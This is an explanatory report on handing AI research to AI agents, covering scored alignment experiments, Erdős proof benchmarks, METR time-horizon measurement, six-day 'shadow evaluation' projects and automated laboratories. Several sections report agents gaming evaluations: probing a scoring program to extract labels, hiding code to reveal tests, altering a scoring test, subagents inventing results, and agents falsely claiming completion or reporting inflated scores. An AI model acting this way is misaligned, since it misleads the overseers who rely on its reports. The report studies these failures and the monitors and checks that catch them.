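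According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the agents' methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved behaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains mostly persisted in Petri, a tool in which an AI model tries to provoke bad behaviour over several conversation turns, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

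Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The researchers had a similar amount of time, up to eight hours each, but they had to submit an idea without seeing how it scored, while the agents could try again after each result.

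This was a large disadvantage. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both kept the model's general abilities intact and scored above zero. A researcher who saw that result might have fixed the problem with a small change. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 scores. The best score is usually partly luck, so the figure is too high on average.

The published figures for deception make the difference look even larger. Anthropic says that the agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%, but the 20% is an average across six people's proposals. The agents' best method did 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues take these results as support for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods and people refine what the agents find. They don't treat any of the results as a direct comparison.

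Giving an agent a researcher's idea to start from made no measurable difference across 30 runs with such an idea and 30 without. The agents still relied on people's earlier work, however. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on one published technique. In another test, removing the survey of earlier research lowered the agents' score by nearly nine points, though each version was run only once.

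The study also partly addressed the doubt about larger models. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, and its best set of training examples closed 65% of the gap on all ten failures together. The released model, after Anthropic's full alignment training, had closed 72%. But the comparison used Petri scores, which the agent had been working to improve, so the two models may differ more in behaviour that Petri didn't test.

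### Open problems in mathematics

Scoring can be much stricter in mathematics, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems whose solutions can be checked this way. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of them, picked 68 that he considered especially interesting and difficult, and Epoch AI made them a test for AI models.

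Five models each got one attempt at each of 68 problems, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four models solved none, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Epoch AI then let GPT-6 Astra try again, often with a larger budget. Across all attempts it solved five problems, at a total cost of more than $220,000.

One of the five problems dates from 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, but GPT-6 Astra disproved this.

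Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that success depended partly on luck. GPT-6 Astra solved one problem in all six attempts, but solved two others only once in three attempts. A single failure is therefore weak evidence that a problem is beyond a model. However, all 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems failed. A model may also find a correct argument but use up its budget before writing all of it in Lean.

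By 29 October 2026, the number of problems solved by people and AI systems had risen to 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI. Epoch AI's own test remains useful because it includes the failures. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that announcements of AI proofs usually leave out how many problems the model failed to solve and how much the attempts cost. Without those numbers, a laboratory can't estimate what it would get for its money.

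### How a score can mislead

Overfitting can raise a score without real improvement, when a method suits one particular test and does worse on new data. Trying many versions is enough to cause it. Suppose the arithmetic team's agent makes 150 versions of the model, and each would get 70% of all possible sums right. On a test of 200 sums, luck typically moves a version's score by about three points. If the versions make unrelated mistakes, the best score will probably be 78% or 79%, although the version that gets it is no better than the rest.

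The agents in the weak-to-strong experiment, which could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, went further. In an extreme case, an agent trained a model many times with different random settings, picked the one that happened to score best, used it to train the next generation and repeated the process. A new set of test questions would expose much of this luck. Using several benchmarks also helps. When Chen and colleagues let agents work against only one, the resulting methods did not generalise.

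An agent can also exploit the scoring program. Some of the agents in the weak-to-strong experiment used it to extract the correct labels. Each example had only two possible labels, so an agent could find the correct one by changing a single answer and seeing whether the score went up. It did this for the five examples it was least sure about. Chen and colleagues used an AI model to monitor agents' work, and it found attempts to cheat in 39 of 1,601 records (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. The researchers excluded the attempts the monitor found, but it may have missed others.

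Such behaviour can make a measurement almost meaningless. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use. In another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

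| How METR counted attempts that cheated | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in every row. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success inflates the horizon. Leaving out the attempts with cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR considers none of the three estimates robust, but it concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models.

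The hardest case is a score that is accurate but no longer measures what people wanted. In the weak-to-strong experiment, one agent had to judge whether pieces of code were correct, so it ran them against tests. This defeated the purpose of the experiment, which was to learn from a weak teacher when no such test exists, though it would be a sensible way to check code elsewhere. Another agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher.

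New test questions don't always reveal this. Wen and colleagues found that the shortcuts in mathematics and coding also worked on the data they had held out for testing. Similarly, a model that has memorised every sum below 100 will do well on any new test of sums below 100.

### Checks before and after the handover

A team can find many of these weaknesses before it starts an agent. It can score one solution it knows is good and one it knows is useless, and fix the scoring program if the useless one does well. Scoring the same solution ten times shows how large an improvement must be to stand out from random variation. Giving a person or another agent a day to cheat on purpose is also worthwhile, but it won't find everything, since none of the researchers on the weak-to-strong experiment predicted their agents' tricks.

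The scoring program should run where the agent can't alter it. In the Erdős test, the agent writes its proof on one isolated system and a clean copy of the checker runs on another. Only the text of the proof passes between them, so the agent gains nothing by tampering with its own tools. But isolation isn't enough when the score reveals the answers. The agents that extracted labels could access the scoring program only through its results. Wen and colleagues found that capping submissions stopped the tricks only when the cap was very strict, such as ten submissions in hundreds of hours.

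For that reason the team also needs a final test that the agents never see and that nobody uses to choose between methods. Chen and colleagues used their held-out benchmark to pick which leading methods to examine further, so they relied on Petri for the final test. The final test should also resemble the intended use. For a method meant for large models, this means training a large model, even if the team can afford to do it only once.

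Two further checks cover what the score leaves out. The first is to measure what an agent might sacrifice to raise the score. Chen and colleagues did this for the models' general abilities, though they tested only mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions. The second is to read the winning method, which is feasible because a person has to study only one method closely, not 150. Wen and colleagues say that understanding and checking their agents' solutions took far less time than inventing them would have.

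How much of this work is worth handing over depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If an agent wrongly claims to have made a program faster, the team finds out when it runs the program. But *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI safety research includes important tasks where neither people nor agents can reliably spot the errors. Automated work on these tasks could look convincing and still be wrong, which would leave a company confident in an unsafe system. These tasks are not safe to hand over on the basis of scores, however high the scores are.

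### Working without people to set the score

Agents already propose, build and run experiments on many scored problems with little help. An automated researcher would also have to produce the score, which means turning a vague aim into a test. This seems to be a weak point, since METR had models design evaluations and found none of them useful. Wen and colleagues expect designing evaluations, rather than proposing and testing ideas, to become the main bottleneck in alignment research.

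The automated researcher would then have to change its own measure when it found a flaw in it. Exploiting a shortcut would raise its score, but a good researcher would report the shortcut and change the test, even if this erased a week of progress. A system that both writes the test and does the work could also make the test easier without anyone noticing. Using separate systems might reduce that risk, but they may share blind spots if they run on the same model.

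It would also need to work with far fewer scores. Karpathy's agent gets a result every five minutes, and Chen's agents got one after about half an hour of training. Some failures of AI systems may appear only after days of work, and each experiment on them could take as long. Chen and colleagues suggest training models to predict which experiments will succeed, and finding quick tests that reliably predict the results of slow ones. Without such shortcuts, an agent that depends on trying hundreds of ideas would lose much of its advantage.

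## Handing over open-ended projects that last for days

In an open-ended project, an agent has few scores to learn from and many chances to go wrong. Suppose the arithmetic team asks an agent whether worked solutions really teach a model arithmetic, and wants a paper in six days. The agent has to read earlier work, decide what counts as learning arithmetic, run dozens of experiments and draw a conclusion, and a bad decision on the first day can waste the remaining five.

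### How errors add up

Suppose a project has 100 steps, the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of success is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 500 steps, it is below 1%.

Agents can also notice and repair mistakes. If the agent catches 90% of its mistakes, only one step in 1,000 leaves a mistake in place, and the chance of getting through 100 steps rises to 90%. Halving the mistake rate without catching any would raise it only to 61%. Success on long projects therefore depends heavily on whether the agent can tell that something is wrong. This is easy when a program crashes and much harder when the agent has chosen unsuitable data.

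METR's time horizons offer a way to test this simple model. If an agent makes fatal mistakes at a constant rate, its success rate is

success rate = (1/2)^(t/h)

where t is again the human time for the task and h is the 50% horizon. The rate is 80% when t is about 0.32h. On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, slightly below the 320 minutes that METR found after revising the tasks. Its 80% horizon should therefore have been 93 minutes, but METR measured 27.

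The agent fails many more short tasks than the formula predicts, probably because tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. As an extreme case, suppose an agent never fails on half of all tasks, but on the other half has a 50% chance of making a fatal mistake in every 37 minutes' worth of human work. It would succeed on 80% of 27-minute tasks and 50% of 289-minute tasks, which matches both measurements. Real tasks don't divide so neatly, but GPT-5's mostly all-or-nothing results on tasks near its horizon fit this pattern. Errors in the estimated human times may also explain part of the gap, because they flatten the curve.

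Whether it helps to run an agent several times depends on why it fails. If it fails half its attempts through bad luck, three independent attempts have an 88% chance of at least one success. If half the tasks are beyond its ability, the chance stays at 50% however often the team tries. Before handing over a long project, a team can learn more by giving the agent a small piece of that project than by looking up the agent's average horizon.

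The formula also assumes that a project fails only when a step goes wrong. But an open-ended project can fail even when the code runs, the experiments finish and the numbers are correct.

### Testing agents on unpublished papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two projects that failed in this way. In its method, called shadow evaluation, an agent works on the central question of a paper that researchers have written but not yet published. Those researchers then grade the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

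The agent can't look up the answer because it isn't online yet. The authors have spent months on the question, so they are more likely than an ordinary conference reviewer to notice a shortcut. The method also resembles real delegation, in which a researcher hands over a question and decides whether the result is useful.

Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In one, a team that included David Africa and Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK AI Security Institute studied whether a language model's personality consists of separate traits that researchers can measure, and control by changing the model's weights (its internal numbers). The other, by Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto and colleagues, is about models that make predictions from tables of data, such as patient records. These models can become less accurate when new data differ from the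 old, and nobody may notice until the correct answers become available. The researchers wanted an alarm that goes off when accuracy drops but not when the data change harmlessly.

For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, including a one-day extension, and $3,000 for model use. It also had a separate budget for GPU experiments, its own virtual computer and web access. It could start subagents to take on part of the work and could check at any time how much money and time it had left. For feedback, it could consult three outside AI reviewing tools and a subagent that saw only the finished paper. The papers' authors worded the questions without hinting at a solution. People stepped in to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline and ask for a more readable draft.

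The authors rejected both papers:

| | Personality project | Alarm project |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (1 to 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (1 to 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (1 to 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (1 to 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (1 to 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Reviewer's confidence (1 to 5) | 4 | 5 |

The agents were much better at the practical work. Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked their collaborators what would go wrong, and nine of 11 expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't fix, but none did. In the alarm project, four rented machines kept crashing because of a missing system folder, and the agent found and fixed the problem. In five logged cases, subagents invented or misreported results. The main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught all five. It also dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

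The agents' first hypotheses were also good, and both reviewers thought them similar to their own early approaches. The serious problems began when those hypotheses failed their first tests.

### Five ways the projects failed

The agents misjudged how much evidence a good paper needs. In the personality project, the agent picked five traits by hand (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) and measured them mainly by counting words from a fixed list for each trait. But it had also trained the model on text typical of the trait, so a higher count might show only that the model had picked up the vocabulary. In the alarm project, the agent tried several signals from inside the prediction model, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal could work, which Nguyen called "proof by example".

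The agents also responded poorly to criticism of their designs. AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, including that the five traits were hand-picked. Africa suggested starting from an established set of personality traits, but the agent had kept its own traits and added qualifications. In the alarm project, the agent went through ten rounds of review and revision, and every round ended in a "Weak Reject". Both agents narrowed their claims until the papers were honest but not very interesting. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewing tool, and mentioned in their final reports that it had recommended accepting early drafts.

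When an approach failed, the agents changed details but didn't start again. The agent in the alarm project considered six approaches and ruled them all out within 14 hours. With more than 100 hours left, it could have started a subagent that knew nothing about the failed attempts. Instead it spent the rest of the project on a paper arguing that the approach couldn't work. This may be partly because the instructions required a paper and gave the agent no way to report that it had found nothing worth publishing.

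Neither agent made good use of its time or money. In the personality project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on its first method after five, when quick tests looked promising. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that agents misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they learned from people, who work much more slowly.

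Finally, the agents stopped following some of their instructions, a problem known as instruction drift. NeurIPS allowed nine pages and both papers ran onto a tenth, so the conference would have rejected them without a review. Each agent also had one paid credit for the best reviewing tool available, and one agent never used it. A project lasting several days produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the scaffold replaces older text with summaries, which can leave out instructions.

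Instruction drift is probably the easiest of these problems to fix, since a simple program can count pages. Poor judgement about evidence is harder to fix and makes the other problems worse. An agent that thinks a small test has settled a question has no reason to run a larger one, return to the idea or spend the rest of its budget. The researchers who ran the study disagree about the underlying cause. Some attribute it to a lack of creativity, while others think the agents became locked into their early conclusions.

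### How far the result can be trusted

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had also answered the same questions themselves and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues didn't test a researcher new to the question over the same six days, so we don't know how a person would have scored. The original authors had months and used far more computing power. But more time might not have helped the agents much, because the reviewers objected mainly to the choice of data and experiments, and the agents left much of their budget unspent.

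The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement will happen soon. The team published the reviews, along with the detailed logs of the project whose paper is now public, so that others can check its interpretation of the results.

The scaffold could also have held the agents back. Both main runs used OpenClaw, which works with models from different companies. A bug in OpenClaw forced 14 restarts in the alarm project and five in the personality project, and each restart lost some of the agent's working context. To check whether the scaffold mattered, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. Whenever the agent stopped with money and time left, a program sent it an AI review and restarted it.

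Most of the same problems returned. The new agent did find and use a real dataset in which the data had shifted, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. But its experiments were again too small to support strong conclusions, and its draft contained badly formatted figures. It also made the opposite budgeting mistake from the first agent. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left when it began writing.

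A stronger model has made similar mistakes on a shorter task. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) describes six preliminary runs in which Claude Fable 5 had to improve a small language model. In one, the agent spent about 72% of its time investigating why training was slow. That left 83 minutes for training and testing, and the agent achieved no reliable improvement.

Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. For now, the shadow evaluations are good evidence that the agents of mid-2026 could do the engineering for a research paper but could not produce a good one, at least on questions like these. They are weaker evidence of how soon AI will speed up its own development, which may depend more on scored problems than on open-ended projects.

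Another benchmark, *Into the Unknown* (2026), could make such tests easier to compare. It has 15 open problems, each based on an existing paper whose author proposed a follow-up and specified what would make it successful. An agent receives the paper, its code and its data and must write the follow-up. Setting the criteria in advance makes it harder for a reviewer to reject a paper merely for taking an unexpected approach.

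### Records and forecasts

Developers have built several kinds of support for long projects. Most of the evidence that this support helps comes from scored problems, so it reflects how fast agents search more than how well they judge.

One remedy is to keep a record outside the model's working memory. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a Sakana AI system in which several agents investigate different ideas. Each agent reads the others' conclusions before a round of experiments and adds its own afterwards. When the researchers tested this on a program for training a mathematics model, two agents that shared their conclusions progressed faster than two that didn't, but their final scores were not clearly better.

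The agents in the shadow evaluations also kept a research log, but they still ignored instructions. A longer record could even make it harder for an agent to change direction if it keeps rereading its reasons for giving up. Lange and colleagues include an option that may help. The system regularly archives and clears the accumulated notes, keeping only the best program, so that old conclusions don't influence the next round.

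Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, add a forecast before each experiment. One agent proposes several experiments, and a model that predicts their value compares them in pairs. It considers how much each would improve the score immediately, how much it would reveal about what to try next, and how many promising follow-ups it would open. The system then calculates

priority = (improvement + β × information + γ × follow-ups) / (1 + β + γ)

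where each criterion is between 0 and 1, and β and γ change with recent progress and the remaining budget.

Suppose a safe experiment scores 0.9 for improvement, 0.2 for information and 0.1 for follow-ups, while a riskier one scores 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9. With β and γ at 1, the riskier experiment wins, 0.7 to 0.4. Near the end of the budget, with β and γ at 0.1, the safe one wins, 0.78 to 0.48. After each experiment, the system compares the forecast with the result and saves what it learned for later forecasts.

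JANUS running GPT-5.6 Sol beat every human baseline on 17 of 30 scored machine-learning tasks, with five hours for each task. Codex running the same model did so on 16, and a combination of the two did so on 19. The improvement is small, although removing the forecasting model clearly hurt performance on three other tasks.

Forecasts of this kind might have discouraged the agent in the alarm project from discarding six approaches in 14 hours, because a larger test of one of them could have revealed a lot. But JANUS can compare its forecasts with a score after every experiment, while the alarm project had no score to measure whether the paper was getting better.

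### Checks, parallel agents and recovery from crashes

The Agentic Scientist also checks the work at each stage. One agent writes a plan, a list of requirements and a hypothesis that an experiment could disprove, but isn't allowed to run anything. Another agent runs the experiment and has to show that it met the requirements. Later, agents remove parts of the winning method one at a time to see which ones matter, and an auditor compares the claims in the paper with the data.

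Such checks cover only what someone thought to include. In two of three runs with the model Kimi K3, the agent altered the test it was being scored on. It counted the trained model's most common answer over several attempts instead of a single answer, which raised the score without improving the training. The automatic checks all missed this, and Lange and colleagues found it by inspecting the programs by hand.

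The same system shows that agents can find a better direction when they have a reliable score. In one project, an agent worked on a method that converts a document into small changes to a language model's weights, so the model can answer questions about the document. When a long document contained several facts, the model confused them. Redesigning the method's network or adding training goals left accuracy at about 52% or lower. Using the question to select which part of the document to use raised it to 91%, and two smaller changes brought it to 98%. The agent could see immediately which kind of change worked, whereas the agents in the shadow evaluations had to infer this from long written reviews.

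People can also supply the missing judgement during the project. An artificial-life conference accepted a paper that researchers had written with a development version of The Agentic Scientist. The researchers chose the direction and benchmarks, set the initial requirements and moved the work to robot control partway through. They also corrected the draft. For example, where it claimed that one method "significantly exceeds" another, they wrote that the two performed about equally well. This is one paper, and its subject and conference differ from those in the shadow evaluations, but the researchers made the kinds of decisions that went wrong in those evaluations.

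Adding more agents helps only up to a point. In tests with one, two and four agents, two reached the single agent's best score in less than half the time, but four brought no further gain. Lange and colleagues suspect that larger groups concentrate on similar small improvements. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) also reports a result in which teams of agents did worse than their best member would have alone.

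A simpler problem is that computers fail during long experiments. *AgentJet* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a system from Alibaba, keeps the model being trained on separate servers from the agents that manage the experiments, so an agent can crash or restart without losing the training. A lead agent writes a short document for each experiment with its purpose, code, settings, time limit and where to save results. Other agents run the experiments and are alerted to a crash immediately, rather than finding it at their next scheduled check.

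Fu and colleagues used the system for a three-day study of batch size, the number of problems a model works through before each update. They wanted to find the smallest size at which a model still learned mathematics well. When one experiment stopped halfway, the agents saved the partial results, reran the experiment and reported both attempts, all without human help.

As in the shadow evaluations, the engineering was sound, including the recovery from the crash, but the leading agent drew too strong a conclusion from a small test. It reported a minimum batch size of 16 for one answer-length setting. The model scored 53.3% at that size and 51.7% at a batch size of 8. The test had only 30 problems, and the agents completed a single run for each size, so chance could easily explain the difference.

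Better models may help more than better scaffolds. Lange and colleagues ran 70 projects with different models and scaffolds, and the model affected the quality of the resulting papers more than the scaffold did, though an AI reviewer judged that quality. Earlier versions of the shadow evaluations, in which Claude Opus 4.8 ran without extended reasoning, produced weaker literature reviews and much worse writing. Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold after those early runs. It made sweeping changes based on a single example, and none of them seemed to fix the basic problems.

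### How to delegate a six-day project

No one has tested a complete procedure for delegating such a project, but the failures suggest where a person's attention would help most.

Before the agent starts, the person should write down what would count as a good answer, preferably with help from someone who knows the field. For the alarm project, the criteria could include tests on several real datasets and a comparison with the best existing alarms, using their original code. The instructions should also state how large a test must be before the agent may abandon an idea, and which parts of the evaluation it must not change. *Into the Unknown* has a useful rule that every number in the paper must match an entry in the experiment logs.

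The budget needs a limit for each stage as well as for the whole project. For example, a $3,000 budget might include $1,000 for exploration, $1,500 for the main experiments and $500 for writing. A program should enforce these limits, along with the page limit and any required reviews, because agents forget instructions over several days. The agent should also be allowed to finish without a paper if it explains what it tried and why it stopped.

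The timing of inspections should depend on what the agent is about to do rather than on a fixed schedule. Both agents in the shadow evaluations gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, so a person who first checked after a day would have been too late to intervene.

| When to inspect | What to look at | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent drops a main idea | The test that the idea failed | The test was small or used artificial data |
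| Before the main experiments | The measure, the comparison and the remaining budget | The measure could improve even if the idea were wrong |
| After the second review | The most serious objection in each review | The same objection returns after the agent has changed only the wording |
| When the agent reports that it has finished | The original question and the paper's main claim | The paper answers an easier question |

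The person overseeing the project should ask for a short record of each major decision, with the evidence, the cost and what would change the decision, and then check a few entries against the original results. Reading everything the agents write would take too long. In one shadow evaluation that *Transect* (2026) analyses, the agents generated 13 million tokens, 89% of them in work passed to subagents. At three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, reading it all would take about 650 hours.

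An agent's report that it has finished is not reliable. In a study covered by *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, ten models working in Claude Code had 849 failed runs, and 641 of those ended with a message that the work was complete. The scores an agent reports also need checking. In one of the Fable 5 runs, the agent's own evaluation scored it at 13% on a mathematics test, while the official evaluation scored it at zero.

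If the agent has relied on a weak test or a poor measure, a correction is usually enough unless it has built much on the result. A restart makes more sense when the same serious objection keeps coming up, or when the agent has replaced the question with an easier one. The new agent should get the question, the data and a list of what the old one tried, including how thoroughly it tested each idea. It shouldn't get the old draft, because it might just edit that instead of starting over.

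Several short starts may also be better than one long one. If each start has a 25% chance of finding a promising direction, four independent starts have a 68% chance of finding at least one. In practice the chance will be lower, because copies of the same model often have similar ideas. Someone still has to recognise the promising direction, so a team isn't ready to delegate the project if nobody on it could tell a good answer from a plausible bad one.

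If each of the four inspections took an hour, supervision would take half a working day, plus the time to write the instructions and read the final paper. This would still save the researcher a lot of time, and it fits current practice at OpenAI, where people step in during most successful tasks of four to eight hours.

### Working without a supervisor

An automated researcher would have to do these inspections itself. Today's agents already have some of the information they need, since AI reviewers noticed most of the faults that the experts considered serious. But the reviewers listed these faults among many minor complaints, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. An automated researcher would have to recognise the one objection that makes the rest of the paper irrelevant.

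Companies might train agents to carry out open-ended projects by rewarding them for papers that an AI reviewer rates highly. First they would need to know whether the reviewer can recognise good work. The subagent that reviewed the papers in the shadow evaluations never recommended acceptance, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. An agent could also learn to earn high ratings through careful wording instead of better experiments.

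The agent would also need to estimate its own speed realistically. If it can repeat an experiment on ten datasets before the deadline, it has little reason to rely on one. It would sometimes have to discard several days of work or finish without a result. A researcher who discovers on the second day that the available data can't answer the question saves the remaining four days by saying so.

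## Running physical experiments

The agents in the shadow evaluations could repeat any experiment that failed, as long as they had money and time left. Laboratory experiments can't always be repeated. Suppose a biology team wants to find a small protein that sticks to a larger one involved in a disease. Someone has to make each candidate, mix it with a sample of the larger protein and measure whether they stick together. If a robot adds the wrong liquid to the last of the sample, an agent can't recover the sample to run the test again.

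Much of the time in a laboratory is also spent waiting, because cells take days to grow and instruments are often busy. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a contract laboratory that spent about two minutes of hands-on work processing each spectrum of a chemical sample but delivered its report four days after the first measurement. Claude Opus 5 processed the raw data in 23 minutes and suggested a follow-up measurement, which the laboratory had made three days after the first one. An agent with only the data files could not have made that measurement sooner.

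Physical failures can also be harder to notice. A program that can't find its data usually stops with an error message. An instrument that measures an empty tube still produces a number, which may look like a negative result.

### AutoDNA

AutoDNA, an automated laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, shows how much of this work agents can already coordinate. Its developers published it in *Nature* on 4 November 2026. A user writes a request in ordinary language, and six agents plan the experiment and run it on more than 20 instruments, with robotic arms moving samples between them. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering*, an earlier version of the paper, describe the agents' roles:

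| Agent | Role |
|---|---|
| Experiment planner | Turns the request into a procedure and decides whether the result is good enough |
| Literature researcher | Finds methods and conditions in published papers |
| Reagent manager | Tracks which chemicals are in stock, so the planner can drop procedures that need others |
| Hypothesis proposer | Suggests why a result was poor |
| Program developer | Writes the code that operates the instruments |
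| Hardware executor and validator | Schedules the instruments, runs the code and checks the results |

The program developer first describes each instrument as a few simple commands. A thermal cycler, which heats and cools samples, has two, one to set the temperature and one to start. The agent wrote working code for a test that detects a genetic sequence when it had these descriptions, but only an outline that no instrument could run when it didn't. It worked out for itself that the robot should close the tubes before heating them. It also noticed that it had forgotten a liquid transfer, which would have left two instruments working on empty wells.

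In another demonstration, the agents improved a method of building DNA one letter at a time. They compared two washing solutions and kept the better one. The yield was still too low, so they added a detergent and used more of the enzyme and other ingredients. Then they tried to shorten the reaction, saw the yield fall and stopped. The final method added a letter successfully 97.7% of the time on average, which is comparable to the rate for a published method that people had optimised. At that rate, 83% of eight-letter strands would be complete (0.977⁸), but only 25% of 60-letter strands. The most common error was a missing letter. Wu and colleagues suspect that the magnetic beads clump together, which they hope to fix.

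The longest demonstration stored data in DNA. The agents converted the data into DNA letters, built 78 strands, stored them, read them back with a sequencing machine and recovered the original data. This took 162.9 hours and 9,365 instrument steps, or about one step a minute. *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* (中村, 2026) reports that the *Nature* version involved 11,382 instrument operations and recovered the data without errors.

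A run of 9,365 steps requires very reliable equipment. If any failed step ruined the experiment, the instruments could fail only about once in 13,500 steps for the run to have an even chance of success. AutoDNA can fix some problems, such as when one experiment needed a heater that another was using and the agents rewrote the code to use a thermal cycler instead. But Wu and colleagues describe only one full storage run, so we don't know how often such runs fail.

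During the run, people only had to restock the reagents. But people also maintain the machines, as 中村 notes, and they had built a laboratory suited to this kind of experiment. The stages of DNA storage were already known. AutoDNA is good evidence that agents can carry out a long procedure with established steps, but its agents didn't have to find out whether an unfamiliar experiment was possible.

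### Who runs the experiment

Most AI systems for laboratory science leave more of the work to people. Some only propose experiments, some guide a person at the bench, and others work in a closed loop, where the results of one experiment determine the next. The table compares five of these systems. The Co-Scientist and Robin rows draw on Thakur's *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next* (2026), the LabOS row on 张, and the last row on The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab*. The SAMPLE row refers to work that Rapp, Bremer and Romero published in 2024.

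| System | Task | Result | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist (Google) | Find existing drugs that might treat a blood cancer | One compound, KIRA6, was most active against one type of cancer cell and less active against two others | Set the goal, chose which proposals to test and ran the tests |
| Robin (FutureHouse) | Find treatments for dry macular degeneration, an eye disease | Several drug candidates and a gene that may help explain how they work | Ran the experiments |
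| LabOS (Stanford and Princeton) | Help with drug targets, cell fusion and stem cells | Researchers have used it for all three | Did the bench work and kept control |
| SAMPLE (University of Wisconsin–Madison) | Find enzymes that tolerate more heat | All four copies of the system found more stable enzymes | Defined the range of possible enzymes and set up the procedure |
| GPT-5 in Ginkgo Bioworks' laboratory | Make a protein more cheaply | Cost fell from $698 to $422 per gram | Prepared, loaded and unloaded reagents and supplies |

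Systems that only propose experiments can still save a lot of time. Researchers at Imperial College London asked Co-Scientist how bacteria of different species exchange DNA, without showing it their unpublished results. In about two days it reached much the same explanation that they had reached through years of experiments. The microbiologist Tiago Costa compared this to starting a 100-metre race at the 30-metre mark. But the team could recognise that the answer was correct only because it had already done the experiments. Similarly, KIRA6's effect on cancer cells in a dish doesn't show that it would be safe or effective in patients.

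Robin also analyses results. After researchers had tested its first ideas, it suggested measuring which genes were active in cells treated with one of the drugs. A gene involved in moving fats out of cells had become more active, which gave the researchers another clue. People still carried out each step, which limited how fast the work could go. OpenAI used a similar arrangement to improve a common method of copying DNA. The model's proposals made the method 79 times as efficient without anyone guiding it, but scientists still had to set up and run the experiments.

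LabOS gives the person at the bench smart glasses with a camera. AI agents watch the work, give instructions and warn them when an experiment departs from the plan. This could help with work that robots can't do, and it might prevent mistakes, but the person has to stay at the bench.

Closed loops are older than today's language models. *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories*, a review of the field, traces them back to Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them itself. Adam's results were published in 2009, and people later confirmed them by hand.

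In the Ginkgo project, GPT-5 had to find a cheap mixture for making proteins outside living cells. A program checked that each proposed experiment made scientific sense and that the machines could carry it out. Such checks are useful because a language model may propose more than a small plastic well can hold. One of the researchers told Scientific American that when the team gave GPT-5 new reagents, it tried to fit in as many as possible.

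The project tested more than 36,000 mixtures in only six rounds, so GPT-5 had to plan thousands of experiments before seeing any of their results. Karpathy's agent, by contrast, could learn from about 100 results one after another in a single night. According to OpenAI, once GPT-5 had web access and relevant papers, it took three rounds to beat the best published cost. This was also a scored problem, with mixtures ranked by cost per gram, and the savings apply to a single test protein.

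### Designing proteins that bind

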